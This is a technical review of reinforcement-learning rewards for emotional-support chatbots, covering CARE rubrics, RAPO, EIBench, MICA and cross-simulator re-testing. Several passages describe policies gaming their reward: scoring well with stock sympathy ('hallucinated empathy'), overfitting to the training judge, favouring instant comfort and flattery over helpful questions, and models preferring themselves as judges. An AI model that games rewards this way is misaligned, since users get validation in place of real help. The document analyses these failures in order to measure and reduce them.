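CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), by Huang and colleagues, keeps written criteria but changes them as the conversation develops. It sorts support into three kinds of empathy. *Affective* empathy recognises and accepts what the person feels, *cognitive* empathy helps them understand their situation, and *proactive* empathy strengthens their ability to act. Before the policy replies, a separate rubric generator model reads the conversation, weights each kind of empathy and writes two to four criteria for each.

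In one training example, someone wants to contact an old friend but feels awkward about being direct. The rubric gives cognitive empathy a weight of 0.40, proactive 0.35 and affective 0.25. Its criteria include accepting the awkwardness as understandable, suggesting a low-pressure way to get in touch and leaving the decision to the person. Each criterion has six levels, from 0 to 5, each with a description. Rubrics in the training data average 7.7 criteria and 971 words.

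The generator, based on Qwen3-8B, was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 1,500 rubrics that another model had written to suit replies from existing support conversations. A fixed table linked each reply's support strategy to a kind of empathy. The table counts questions, restatements and the "others" category, which includes greetings and small talk, as cognitive. Based on the frequencies in Liu and colleagues' data, about 45 per cent of ESConv supporter messages therefore count as cognitive. This may partly explain why, after this stage, the generator gave cognitive empathy the highest weight throughout the conversation.

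The second stage used 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The generator wrote a rubric without seeing the replies, and a judge used it to score both. The more clearly the scores favoured the reply people preferred, the more reward the generator received. A smaller reward encouraged the generator to rank the three kinds of empathy in line with the strategies in the preferred reply.

The generator then stays fixed while the policy trains. Simulated users still supply the messages, but the rubric score replaces the emotion score as the reward. For each kind of empathy, the program averages the scores on its criteria, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then combines the averages using the weights:

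$$r = w_{\text{aff}}\,s_{\text{aff}} + w_{\text{cog}}\,s_{\text{cog}} + w_{\text{pro}}\,s_{\text{pro}}$$

In an invented example, two replies answer the student who can't face her parents. Reply A dwells on how frightened she must be. Reply B says little about the fear but helps her work out what she expects her parents to do and how to start the conversation. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.60 and B scores 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.58.

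| | Affective | Cognitive | Proactive | Reward with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Reply B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, B wins 0.63 to 0.57, even though the replies and the judge's scores are the same. In a group of these two replies, GRPO's rescaling also makes a lead of 0.02 update the policy as strongly as a lead of 0.2.

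A smaller change in the weights has the same effect. In one of CARE's published rubrics, for a parent who blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, affective empathy has a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and proactive 0.25. With these weights, B beats A by 0.595 to 0.590. The order of priorities is unchanged, with comfort first, but the policy would learn to comfort less and explain more. A developer who sets weights by hand should check how often small changes affect which reply wins.

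### How much the changing rubric contributes

Huang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the reward replaced and tested each on SAGE, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Reward | SAGE score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model that gives one number | 22.9 | 65% |
| Rubrics from a generator trained only by imitation | 28.2 | 62% |
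| Changing weights, six fixed criteria | 41.6 | 41% |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 24% |
| Full CARE rubric | 91.4 | 2% |

Using equal weights lowered performance by 27 points and using fixed criteria lowered it by 50, so tailoring the criteria to each reply mattered more than weighting the kinds of empathy. Some of the 50-point drop may be due to poor criteria, since the test used only one fixed set.

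The learned reward model scored 22.9, but this is weak evidence against such models in general. The model came from *MICA*, which scored 79.0 in the same team's tests when it used its own method of dividing credit among turns. The low score shows that this reward model worked badly in a training loop built for something else.

The generator's agreement with human judgement improved much less than the SAGE score did. On 166 pairs of replies it had not seen, the full generator's rubrics scored the reply people preferred higher in 59.4 per cent of cases, tied the two in 11.5 per cent and scored the other reply higher in 29.1 per cent. Agreement was 49.3 per cent before any training and 47.6 per cent after imitation alone. With 166 pairs, the standard error is nearly four points, so the final generator is probably better than the untrained one.

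From the imitation-only generator to the full one, agreement with people rose 12 points, while the score on SAGE rose 63. The kinds of empathy the rubrics favoured may partly explain this larger gain. Preference training made affective empathy the highest priority early in a conversation, with cognitive empathy overtaking it at around the eighth turn. Practice conversations lasted eight turns, so the policy probably trained mostly under rubrics that put feelings first. Most of SAGE's simulated users want someone to understand or acknowledge them, so they would respond well to that emphasis.

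On EQ-Bench 3, CARE improved the overall score but had lower warmth scores than RLVER and *MICA*, and this held under three different judges. Its replies used less paraphrasing and advice than RLVER's and more reappraisal (helping someone see the situation differently). The paper's ethics statement warns that an adaptive reward could make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and the two are hard to separate in reappraisal.

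### The objection that a score explains nothing

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to training on rubric scores at all. A policy that keeps writing "I'm sorry to hear that" can score well on general criteria while the user loses interest, a failure they call "hallucinated empathy". A single score also hides why a reply failed. One reply may score 0.3 because it gave advice too early and another because it dismissed the person's feelings, but the policy gets the same signal for both.

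RAPO (reaction aware policy optimization) trains a policy on simulated users' reactions to its replies. GPT-4o first picks out the turns in ESConv where the supporter's reply changed the person's mood or the course of the conversation, which removes many stock phrases from the training data. At each of these turns, the policy writes several replies and a simulated user reacts to each. A reward model then compares the replies and reactions, ranks them, and writes a short critique of each. GRPO trains the policy on the scores from this ranking.

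The critique also trains the policy directly, through a step called self-distillation. Suppose the worst reply to the student begins "You should tell them tonight", she answers that she can't even look at them, and the critique is that the advice came before any question about what she fears. The program shows the policy this feedback and recalculates how probable it finds each word of its own reply. The probability of "should" after "You" might be 0.5 without the feedback and 0.1 with it. Training then moves the policy's probability without the feedback towards 0.1. The policy learns which words caused the trouble, which it couldn't learn from a low score for the whole reply.

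The improvement on EmoHarbor's five-point scale was small.

| Starting model | Untrained | Rubric scores only | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.04 |

In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, Ye, Zhao and colleagues kept the self-distillation but replaced the simulated reactions with rubric rewards. The overall score fell from 2.27 to 2.18, but the score for solving the problem rose slightly, from 1.86 to 1.90, as did the score for improving the person's mood, from 1.26 to 1.28. If reactions were a much better guide than rubrics to what helps people, we would expect those two scores to fall.

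The objection applies mainly to rubrics that never change and whose scores the developer combines into one number. CARE writes criteria for the student's current message, so a stock apology should score poorly if the criteria ask for something specific. Its judge also scores each criterion separately. If a reply gets 5 for accepting her fear and 1 for respecting her pace, the developer can see what went wrong, and that information is lost only when the program averages the scores. A developer could turn the low-scoring criteria into critiques and train on them with self-distillation, without simulating a reaction, though neither team tried this combination.

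Simulated reactions also have biases. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained a policy on such reactions and found that the policy's judgments of who was at fault in personal conflicts shifted. The shift depended on a simulated user who gave higher rewards to the replies that validation-seekers prefer. A rubric can include a rule that the user might not like, such as the penalty for flattery in PERM's bystander score. But a developer has to think of the rule first, and the affective empathy criteria in CARE's published examples mostly reward making the person feel accepted.

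## Giving credit to single turns or to the whole conversation

Suppose the student who failed her exam exchanges eight turns with a chatbot, and her emotion score rises from 40 to 72. The second reply asked what she expected her parents to do, the fifth told her to cheer up, and the seventh helped her plan how to start the phone call. The final score can't show which replies helped and which she put up with, but training still has to assign an advantage to each one.

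One option is to give all eight the same advantage, calculated from the final score, as Wang and colleagues did in RLVER. "Cheer up" then gets as much credit as the question about her parents. Such errors tend to cancel out, because clumsy replies should turn up more often in bad conversations, but this takes many training conversations. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of training language models to do long searches for information, describes this approach as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to important early steps.

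Another option is to score each reply separately. This gives eight scores per conversation instead of one, but it makes the replies harder to compare. The third replies in four practice conversations answer four different messages, because the user's third message depends on the chatbot's first two replies. To compare replies to the same message, a program could sample four replies at every turn and continue from each, but over eight turns that would produce 4⁸ = 65,536 conversations. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing six replies to the same message, but their rubric scores don't account for the rest of the conversation.

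A mixture gives credit both for the single turn and for what the whole conversation achieves. Two 2026 projects, EIBench and MICA, developed such mixtures for emotional dialogue and tested what each part contributes.

### How EIBench scores a conversation

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios in which a language model plays the user. It includes four types of scene, whereas SAGE covers only people seeking support.

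| Scene | What the chatbot has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Comfort someone upset by an outside event | A woman laid off after eight years hasn't told her family |
| Defence | Keep to a limit under pressure, without coldness | A customer demands a refund after the deadline |
| Repair | Win back trust after its own mistake | The chatbot plays a partner who forgot an anniversary |
| Charm | Build rapport by speaking first | The chatbot plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate |

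The simulated user has two states, each scored from 0 to 100. One is the intensity of negative emotion, such as sadness in Support scenes and anger in Defence scenes. The other is the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust the chatbot and keep talking. The two can move separately. For example, a customer may calm down but still decide never to deal with the company again. After each reply, the simulator changes each state by up to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases.

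Each scenario also has three *anchors*, which give the values of the two states at the start, after a realistic success, and after a clear failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed them using a rubric that describes how a user would talk at each level, and a second model checked them. The success anchor doesn't require a perfect ending. In a Defence scene, for example, the customer may still dislike the refusal.

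The program scores each state by its progress from the start value towards success, which counts as +1, or towards failure, which counts as −1. The final score is the average for the two states. Take a scenario that starts with negative emotion at 75 and the relationship at 20, with success at 30 and 55 and failure at 95 and 0. If the conversation ends at 57 and 27, the scores are

$$\frac{75 - 57}{75 - 30} = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{27 - 20}{55 - 20} = 0.2$$

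and the final score is 0.3. Zhu and colleagues multiply averages by 100, so this would appear as +30.

In this example, the failure anchor for negative emotion is only 20 points from the start, while the success anchor is 45 points away. Making the user ten points angrier lowers the score for that state by 0.5, while making them ten points calmer raises it by only 0.22. Uneven anchors like these give a policy an incentive to avoid replies that might upset the user.

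### Why the turn rewards need centring

GRPO runs eight conversations for each scenario and calculates each one's advantage from the final scores. Zhu and colleagues add a reward for each turn, equal to half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. The simulator already produces both changes when it writes the user's next message, so this reward needs no extra model calls.

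The obvious way to combine the two signals is to multiply each turn reward *r* by a weight α and add it to the conversation's advantage *A*. If *r̄* is the average turn reward in the conversation, the sum can be rewritten as

$$A + \alpha r_t = (A + \alpha \bar r) + \alpha (r_t - \bar r)$$

The first bracket is the same for every turn, so it changes the credit for the conversation as a whole. Only the last term distinguishes one turn from another. Zhu and colleagues keep that term and drop the extra *αr̄*, which gives the *centred* credit:

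$$A_t = A + \alpha (r_t - \bar r)$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so this formula moves credit between turns without changing the conversation's average. The table shows a three-turn conversation with an advantage of +1 and a weight of 15, the value the team used.

| Turn | Change in negative emotion | Change in relationship | Turn reward | Centred credit | Uncentred credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
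| 1 | −7 | +5 | +0.06 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −6 | +4 | +0.05 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| Average | | | +0.03 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

For the second turn, the centred credit is 1 + 15 × (−0.02 − 0.03) = 0.25, and the uncentred credit is 1 + 15 × (−0.02) = 0.70. The weight has to be as large as 15 because advantages are usually around 1 in size, while turn rewards differ from their average by only a few hundredths.

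The extra 0.45 in the uncentred version is a problem because GRPO depends on comparing conversations. For example, if another conversation in the group has an advantage of −0.5 but an average turn reward of +0.04, adding the raw rewards raises its average credit to −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, and training reinforces a conversation that did worse than its group. This happens more often as the policy improves, because more conversations have positive turn rewards.

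Raw turn rewards also count the same progress twice, since they add up to the total change in the user's state, which the final score already measures. The bonus for each reply depends on the average turn reward, so the same total improvement produces a larger bonus in a shorter conversation. A total improvement of 0.24 adds 0.9 to the reward for each reply if it takes four turns and 0.45 if it takes eight.

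Centred credit can also reduce the penalty on a good reply in a bad conversation. If the conversation's advantage is −1 and the turn rewards are −0.04, +0.05 and −0.04, the credits are −1.45, −0.10 and −1.45. Training then strongly discourages the two poor replies and hardly affects the good one. A final score alone would discourage all three equally.

### What each part of EIBench's method contributed

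Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the full method and with each of three parts removed. The average includes Defence scenes, on which the models did worst.

| Training | Charm | Repair | Support | Average of all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +14.6 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Without turn rewards | +22.6 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| Without centring | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
| Without the floor on the spread | +37.2 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |
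| Full method | +37.8 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |

Without turn rewards, the model stopped improving after about 80 of the 250 training steps. Without centring, its reward rose at first but began to fall soon after the average became positive. This timing fits the idea that raw turn rewards do more damage once most conversations go well. In Charm scenes, the uncentred version ended slightly below the untrained model.

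The floor keeps GRPO from turning tiny score differences into large advantages. When the standard deviation of final scores in a group falls below 0.1, the program divides by 0.1 instead. Scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 would normally produce advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, but with the floor they produce ±0.15 and ±0.05.

The team concluded that a final reward alone is too sparse a signal for this kind of dialogue. That may be true of EIBench, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on final emotion scores alone produced large gains on SAGE. The two tasks differ in their simulators, starting models and scene types. The ablation has only one score per version and no measure of variation between training runs. The 27-point gap between the full method and the version without turn rewards is probably too large to be chance, but the eight points attributed to the floor are less certain.

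### How EMPA describes what a user needs

MICA also combines two kinds of credit, but it takes its reward from a different benchmark, *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The simulated users in *EMPA* have lasting preferences and memories, and may resist help. One model plays the user, a second judges the chatbot's replies, and a third, the director, can release a memory, change the pace or end the conversation.

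Before the conversation, the judge estimates how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the user needs. Huang and colleagues later used the same three kinds in their rubrics. After each reply, the judge records progress or setbacks on each kind, citing evidence from the text. A reply earns credit for bringing the user closer to having these needs met, so warm words earn little when the user mainly needs to understand a conflict.

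The test has 30 scenarios, of which 87 per cent are hard or extreme and half involve defensive users. EMPA's overall score weights the outcome at 40 per cent, efficiency at 20 per cent, and how steadily the chatbot kept to the user's needs at 40 per cent. In *MICA*'s experiments, conversations could last up to 45 turns.

To check whether empty warmth could score well on the measure, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The measured effect fell in 82 per cent of cases. A simpler measure, which counted the strength of a reply's effect but not its direction, rose on average. The replacements were deliberately poor, so the test provides little evidence about a policy that has learned subtler flattery.

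### MICA's two kinds of advantage

*MICA* treats the user's three unmet needs as coordinates, with zero meaning that a need is fully met. The distance from that point is

$$\phi = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

and the reward for a turn is the fall in this distance, which the paper calls the incremental distance reward. Suppose the student's needs are 6 for understanding, 8 for comfort and 0 for help with acting, so the distance is 10. A reply that reduces the need for comfort by 2 leaves a distance of √(36 + 36) = 8.49 and earns 1.51. The same amount of progress in understanding leaves √(16 + 64) = 8.94 and earns 1.06. Two points of encouragement to act, which she doesn't need, would increase the distance to 10.20 and cost 0.20.

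If the reward were the distance itself, it would depend on the earlier conversation as well as the quality of the reply. A strong reply might reduce the distance from 10 to 7, while a poor one late in a good conversation might increase it from 2 to 3. The poor reply would get the higher reward, because 3 is closer to zero than 7. The incremental reward, which is the reduction in distance, gives the strong reply +3 and the poor one −1. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B that used the same method of comparing turns for both rewards, rewarding the distance itself produced an EMPA score of 18.2, and rewarding the change produced 38.5.

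The reward for one turn doesn't include later benefits, so *MICA* also calculates a *return* for each turn. This is the turn's own reward plus all later rewards, which are discounted by 5 per cent for each turn of delay. The turn-level advantage compares this return with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations from that opening. The group-level advantage compares the turn's immediate reward with the rewards of all turns in the group. *MICA* then averages the two advantages.

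The comparisons differ because returns depend on how much of the conversation is left, while immediate rewards showed no trend from turn to turn. *MICA* avoids the second network that PPO uses to predict returns, on the grounds that this network is hard to train over long conversations.

Suppose a group contains only two conversations with the student. In one, the chatbot first asks what she expects her parents to do, and its three turns earn rewards of 0, 2 and 2. In the other, it first tells her that she is strong, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

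| First reply | Immediate reward | Return | Turn-level advantage | Group-level advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | 3.7 | +1.00 | −1.31 | −0.15 |
| Reassurance | 1 | 1.9 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Reassurance gets more credit than the question when only immediate rewards count, but the question gets more under the average. The question's credit is still slightly negative because later replies in the same conversation earned much higher immediate rewards. It would be +0.31 if the return had 70 per cent of the weight.

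### What MICA gained

The team trained models on 727 scenarios in an adapted version of EMPA and compared three ways of using the same turn rewards. One, GRPO, added them up into one total per conversation. Another, REINFORCE++, compared each immediate reward with all the others in the training batch. The table gives EMPA scores averaged over three runs.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
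|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 13.3 | 68.9 |
| One total per conversation | 28.2 | 33.7 | 73.6 |
| Immediate reward for each turn | 50.3 | 36.9 | 78.3 |
| *MICA*'s mixture | 58.2 | 41.5 | 84.2 |

The total is equivalent to a final score here, because every conversation in a group starts from the same point and the falls in distance add up to the whole distance the user moved. The mixture beat the total by 8 to 30 points. Gains over GRPO on single-turn tests of emotional understanding were small, usually one to three points.

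Another ablation used each half of the mixture alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, returns gave 54.5 and immediate rewards 50.8. For Qwen3-8B, immediate rewards did better, at 38.5 against 36.1 for returns. The mixture did better than either half on both models, but looking further ahead wasn't consistently better than scoring the next reaction.

Replacing the judge used in training with either of two other models changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. But using a separate judge adds to training time. Scoring all the conversations in one training step took about 30 minutes for the smaller models, while a whole EIBench step with Qwen3-8B took seven minutes. This comparison is rough because the conversations and hardware differed.

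The company Nature Select developed both EMPA and MICA, so a comparison by another lab is useful. Huang and colleagues reproduced MICA on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it scored 52.1 on EMPA, twice RLVER's 26.1, and also scored far higher on SAGE. When they used their own rubric reward in both training loops, MICA's loop scored 87.4 on SAGE and RLVER's scored 91.4. They conclude that the reward can matter as much as the training method.

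In that experiment, the rubric scored each reply, so RLVER's loop no longer gave every turn the same final score. Because the change improved both the reward criteria and the division of credit, the experiment doesn't show that credit assignment is unimportant.

Huang's team also asked fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds to choose the best reply in sampled conversations. They chose the rubric-trained model 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER 24.6 per cent and MICA 23.9 per cent. MICA's large lead over RLVER with simulated users disappeared when people compared single replies, although such a comparison can't detect benefits that build up over many turns.

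### Do turn rewards favour instant comfort?

A reward based on the student's next reaction would favour telling her she is strong over asking what her parents will do, even if the question would help her more three turns later. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences already has this effect, because it gives too much weight to how helpful a reply seems at the time. In EMPA, several capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, kept validating the user's feelings without moving on to understanding or action. The team didn't test whether preference training caused this.

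Centring solves only part of this problem. It stops a policy from raising a conversation's average credit by collecting small moments of relief, but credit within the conversation still follows the immediate reaction. Suppose the second turn in the EIBench example, with its reward of −0.02, was the question about the parents, and the third reply succeeded because of her answer. A final score would give the question a credit of 1, but centred credit gives it 0.25 and the third reply 1.30. If the conversation's advantage had been +0.5, the question's credit would have been −0.25, and training would have discouraged the question.

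A larger weight makes this worse. At a weight of 20, the question in the original example would receive no credit. Zhu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and found that the average score peaked at 10 to 15 and then fell. They suggest that a weight of 20 gives too much importance to the turn signal, but they didn't examine whether the model had begun to avoid difficult questions.

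The instructions for EIBench's simulator limit the reward for instant comfort. One kind sentence should not produce a large improvement, a repeated approach loses its effect after two or three uses, and a very upset user gives little credit for vague niceties. But some of these rules also hold back rewards for good early replies. One published character must not soften in the first three or four turns whatever the chatbot writes, so a sensible question in those turns earns little more than a platitude would, and only the final score can reward it.

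*MICA*'s return is a more direct safeguard because it credits a reply with later progress. The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment that varied the weight of the return from 0 to 1, with five trials at each setting. With no weight on the return, the model passed an average of 8.0 of EMPA's 30 cases and its conversations lasted 26.9 turns. With all the weight on the return, it passed 8.4 cases and conversations lasted 32.3 turns. With an equal mix, it passed 9.0 cases.

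The paper interprets the longer conversations as a sign that the model no longer rushed to close them, but they could equally come from a model that reassures people for longer. The difference in passes is also small relative to the standard deviation of 2.55 cases in the results without the return. The equal mix had a clearer effect on consistency, reducing the standard deviation to 0.71. An earlier ablation with the same model showed a larger benefit from mixing, with 8.7 passes against 6.0 for immediate rewards alone.

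A published conversation with a MICA-trained model also shows that turn-level scores may barely distinguish between replies. The user is delighted to have learned to parallel park and gradually recalls old humiliations. The model praises the user's growth in all twelve replies and asks only rhetorical questions. The judge gives eleven of the replies the same marks, one point on each kind of empathy. The user had good news and may have needed nothing more challenging, but with such uniform marks, the model could learn little from the immediate reward about which replies were better.

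Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs*, took the long view further by simulating the rest of the conversation after each candidate reply. A critic model judges whether the problem has been solved, and the simulation stops when it has or when the turns run out. The reward is the average of the critic's score *c* and one divided by the number of turns *n*:

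$$r = \frac{c + 1/n}{2}$$

A small reward model learns to predict, from the conversation and the reply, whether this value passes a threshold, and GRPO then trains the policy on its predictions. A hard question can earn credit this way, but the formula also favours quick solutions. A critic's score of 0.6 after two turns gives 0.55, while a score of 0.9 after eight turns gives only 0.51. If the threshold fell between these values, the reward model would learn to count the quick, weaker solution as a success and the slow, better one as a failure.

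On ESConv, this training raised a Qwen2.5 model's success rate from 26.5 to 41.5 per cent, while preference training on the same simulations reached 31.5 per cent. The ablation study compares training algorithms and types of reward model but has no version that rewards only the user's next reaction, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from simulating future turns.

None of these projects directly measured whether turn rewards teach a model to avoid hard questions. A researcher could test this by collecting 200 points in conversations where a policy might either ask a hard question or offer comfort, then simulating ten endings for each choice. They could then check whether the reply with the higher turn reward also leads to the higher average final score. With six further turns per conversation, this would take about 24,000 simulator calls, less than a tenth of the 256,000 in one EIBench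 training run.

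## Re-testing with other judges and other simulated users

Scoring the finished model with a judge and a simulated user that were not used in training is the easiest way to check whether it has learned to give better support or only to score well in training. Gains that come from fitting the training judge or simulated user should shrink in this test.

Changing only the judge takes very little work because the new judge can score saved conversations, but changing the simulated user requires new conversations because its replies will differ. On SAGE, replacing the simulated user also changes the judge.

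### RLVER with three newer models

The best RLVER model scored 79.2 on SAGE with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user, but DeepSeek-V3 had also supplied its training rewards. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models in its place. They also ran two benchmarks not used in RLVER's training, EQ-Bench 3 and EMPA, which tracks a user's needs through a long conversation. The table gives averages of three runs and includes Kardia-R1, the model trained with one fixed rubric.

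| Benchmark and model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| SAGE, RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| SAGE, Kardia-R1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 63.5 |
| EMPA, untrained | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| EMPA, RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| EMPA, Kardia-R1 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| EQ-Bench 3, untrained | 42.5 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| EQ-Bench 3, RLVER | 44.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
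| EQ-Bench 3, Kardia-R1 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 |

RLVER still beats the untrained model on SAGE by 33 to 46 points, which is 50 to 70 per cent of the 66-point lead in its own paper. Overfitting may not explain all of the decrease. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini, the untrained model scores so close to zero that a stricter simulated user can hardly lower its score, but RLVER's score can drop much further.

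The newer models also use the scale differently. With GPT-5.5, no RLVER conversation reached the top score and 1 per cent failed, while with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 22 per cent reached the top and 30 per cent failed. Kardia-R1 scores almost the same as RLVER under GPT-5.5 but 21 points lower under DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

On EMPA, RLVER scored 11 points higher than the untrained model under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 1.3 and 3.8 points lower under the other two. Those deficits are about as large as the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that RLVER showed no gain there. EMPA's overall score also includes an efficiency component, on which a model that achieves almost nothing can still score about 30. On the outcome component alone, RLVER scored 1.9 under Gemini and 10.5 under GPT-5.5, while the untrained model scored 4.4 and 16.7.

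Under all three judges, Kardia-R1 beat the untrained model on SAGE but lost to it on the other two benchmarks. Changing only the judge and still testing on SAGE would therefore have made its gain look robust.

Other differences between the set-ups may explain part of RLVER's drop. Wang and colleagues warn that the prompt given to the tested model strongly affects its score, and they used a one-sentence prompt for the commercial models. Their own models were trained with a longer prompt that set the goal of cheering up a friend, and might do worse without it. RLVER's score also depends on the version, with the four scoring from 61.7 to 79.2 in the original test. The stricter simulated user, also played by DeepSeek-V3, had already lowered the best model's score to 59.6.

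In the same table, CARE, the rubric method that Huang's team developed, gained 80 points over the untrained model on EMPA under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 68 under Gemini and 15 under GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the example rubrics for CARE's training, and a smaller DeepSeek model had scored the policy's replies, so using a related model as the judge may have raised CARE's gain. That can't fully explain the drop across judges, because the model that Huang's team trained with *MICA*'s method showed a similar one, from 37 points to 12 and then 2, and its reward didn't come from DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 may simply be a stricter judge on this benchmark.

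### A second simulator for EIBench

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 existing models with each of two simulated users on EIBench, their benchmark of support, boundary-keeping, repair and rapport scenes. One simulated user was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which also supplied the rewards in training, and the other was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each ranked higher when they also played the user. Qwen3-Max came third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with itself and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Two cases are limited evidence of self-preference, and the shifts are not unusually large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 8.9 points when the simulated user changed from Qwen3-Max to itself, but MiniMax-M2.5, from an unrelated company, gained 9.2 from the same change. Any self-preference also didn't extend to the whole Qwen family, since Qwen3.6-Max-Preview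 scored slightly higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user than with Qwen3-Max.

The rankings have a correlation of 0.93 without the two models that scored themselves, but only about 0.70 with all 15 models, as calculated from the published ranks. Including self-scored models can therefore make a stable benchmark look unstable, which is a good reason not to let a model score itself.

The trained models lost some of their advantage with the unfamiliar simulator.

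| Model | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −22.4 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | +28.7 | +18.9 |

The smaller model kept 90 per cent of its gain (40.3 points out of 44.8), but the larger one kept about half (13.1 out of 25.3). The trained 32-billion-parameter model beat every commercial system in the comparison when Qwen3-Max played the user, but seven of the 15 existing models scored higher than it did when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user.

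These tests can distinguish overfitting from a generally harder simulated user better than the RLVER comparison can, because they include 13 models that were not trained with either simulator. Those models' scores rose by 1.3 points on average when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the training simulator, while the trained models' scores fell by 5.8 and 9.8 points. The trained models therefore lost about 7 and 11 points relative to the others, which is a reasonable estimate of how much of their score depended on the training simulator.

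For the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was largest in support scenes (9.1 points) and rapport scenes (8.2), and smaller where the chatbot had to admit a mistake or hold a boundary. Zhu and colleagues suggest that warmth is more a matter of taste, whereas an apology or a refusal is a concrete act that two simulators can recognise in the same way. If they are right, a single simulator is least reliable in the scenes that matter most for an emotional-support chatbot.

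### A gain on one benchmark and a loss on another

Wei and colleagues trained their models with SAGE's emotion score and also tested them on EIBench, with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. They trained one variant equally on all 24 user states.

| Training | SAGE | EIBench average | Support | Defence | Repair | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | −22.4 | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 |
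| Uniform practice | 72.0 | −9.8 | −34.3 | −2.6 | −14.7 | +12.8 |
| 24 user states, sampled equally | 69.4 | −40.6 | −75.2 | −12.7 | −51.5 | −28.8 |
| Full dual loop | 79.2 | −7.6 | −27.6 | −6.3 | −11.6 | +17.5 |

The variant with 24 states gained 15.6 points on SAGE but lost 18.2 on EIBench. Its score fell most in Charm scenes, by 43 points, but was lowest in support scenes, the type of conversation that SAGE covers. Its score of −75 in support scenes means that the average user ended three quarters of the way from the starting point to a clear failure.

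Wei and colleagues conclude that varied users help only if the program chooses which ones to practise on. That fits the full method's better results but doesn't explain why the same variant improved on SAGE. The variant may have learned replies that please SAGE's characters but annoy EIBench's, which give little credit for vague or repeated kindness. The result may also come from one bad training run, since the team trained this variant only once. Human raters who read its conversations gave it 2.7 out of 4, above the untrained model's 2.3, so the damage was not obvious in those transcripts.

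The two teams' gains on Qwen3-8B show how much a method benefits from being tested on the benchmark it trained with. Wei's dual loop gained 25.4 points on SAGE and 14.9 on EIBench. Zhu's method, which trained on EIBench, gained 12.4 on SAGE and 44.8 on EIBench. It is encouraging that both methods improved both scores.

### Two scores for one untrained model

The SAGE gains in that comparison start from very different baselines. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B scores 16.3 on SAGE in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 53.9 in Wei and colleagues' paper. The model is the same, so the gap of almost 38 points must come from differences in the test.

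The two papers report the same EIBench result, −22.4, and their figures for all four scenes match to the decimal. Independent runs of a noisy benchmark rarely match so closely, so both sets of figures may come from one measurement. The match therefore doesn't show that the teams ran the model in the same way.

The lower score fits the original benchmark better. Zhang and colleagues, who created SAGE, tested the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored 19.1. A score of 53.9 would put an untrained eight-billion-parameter model level with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 53.7. Something in Wei's set-up probably made the test easier.

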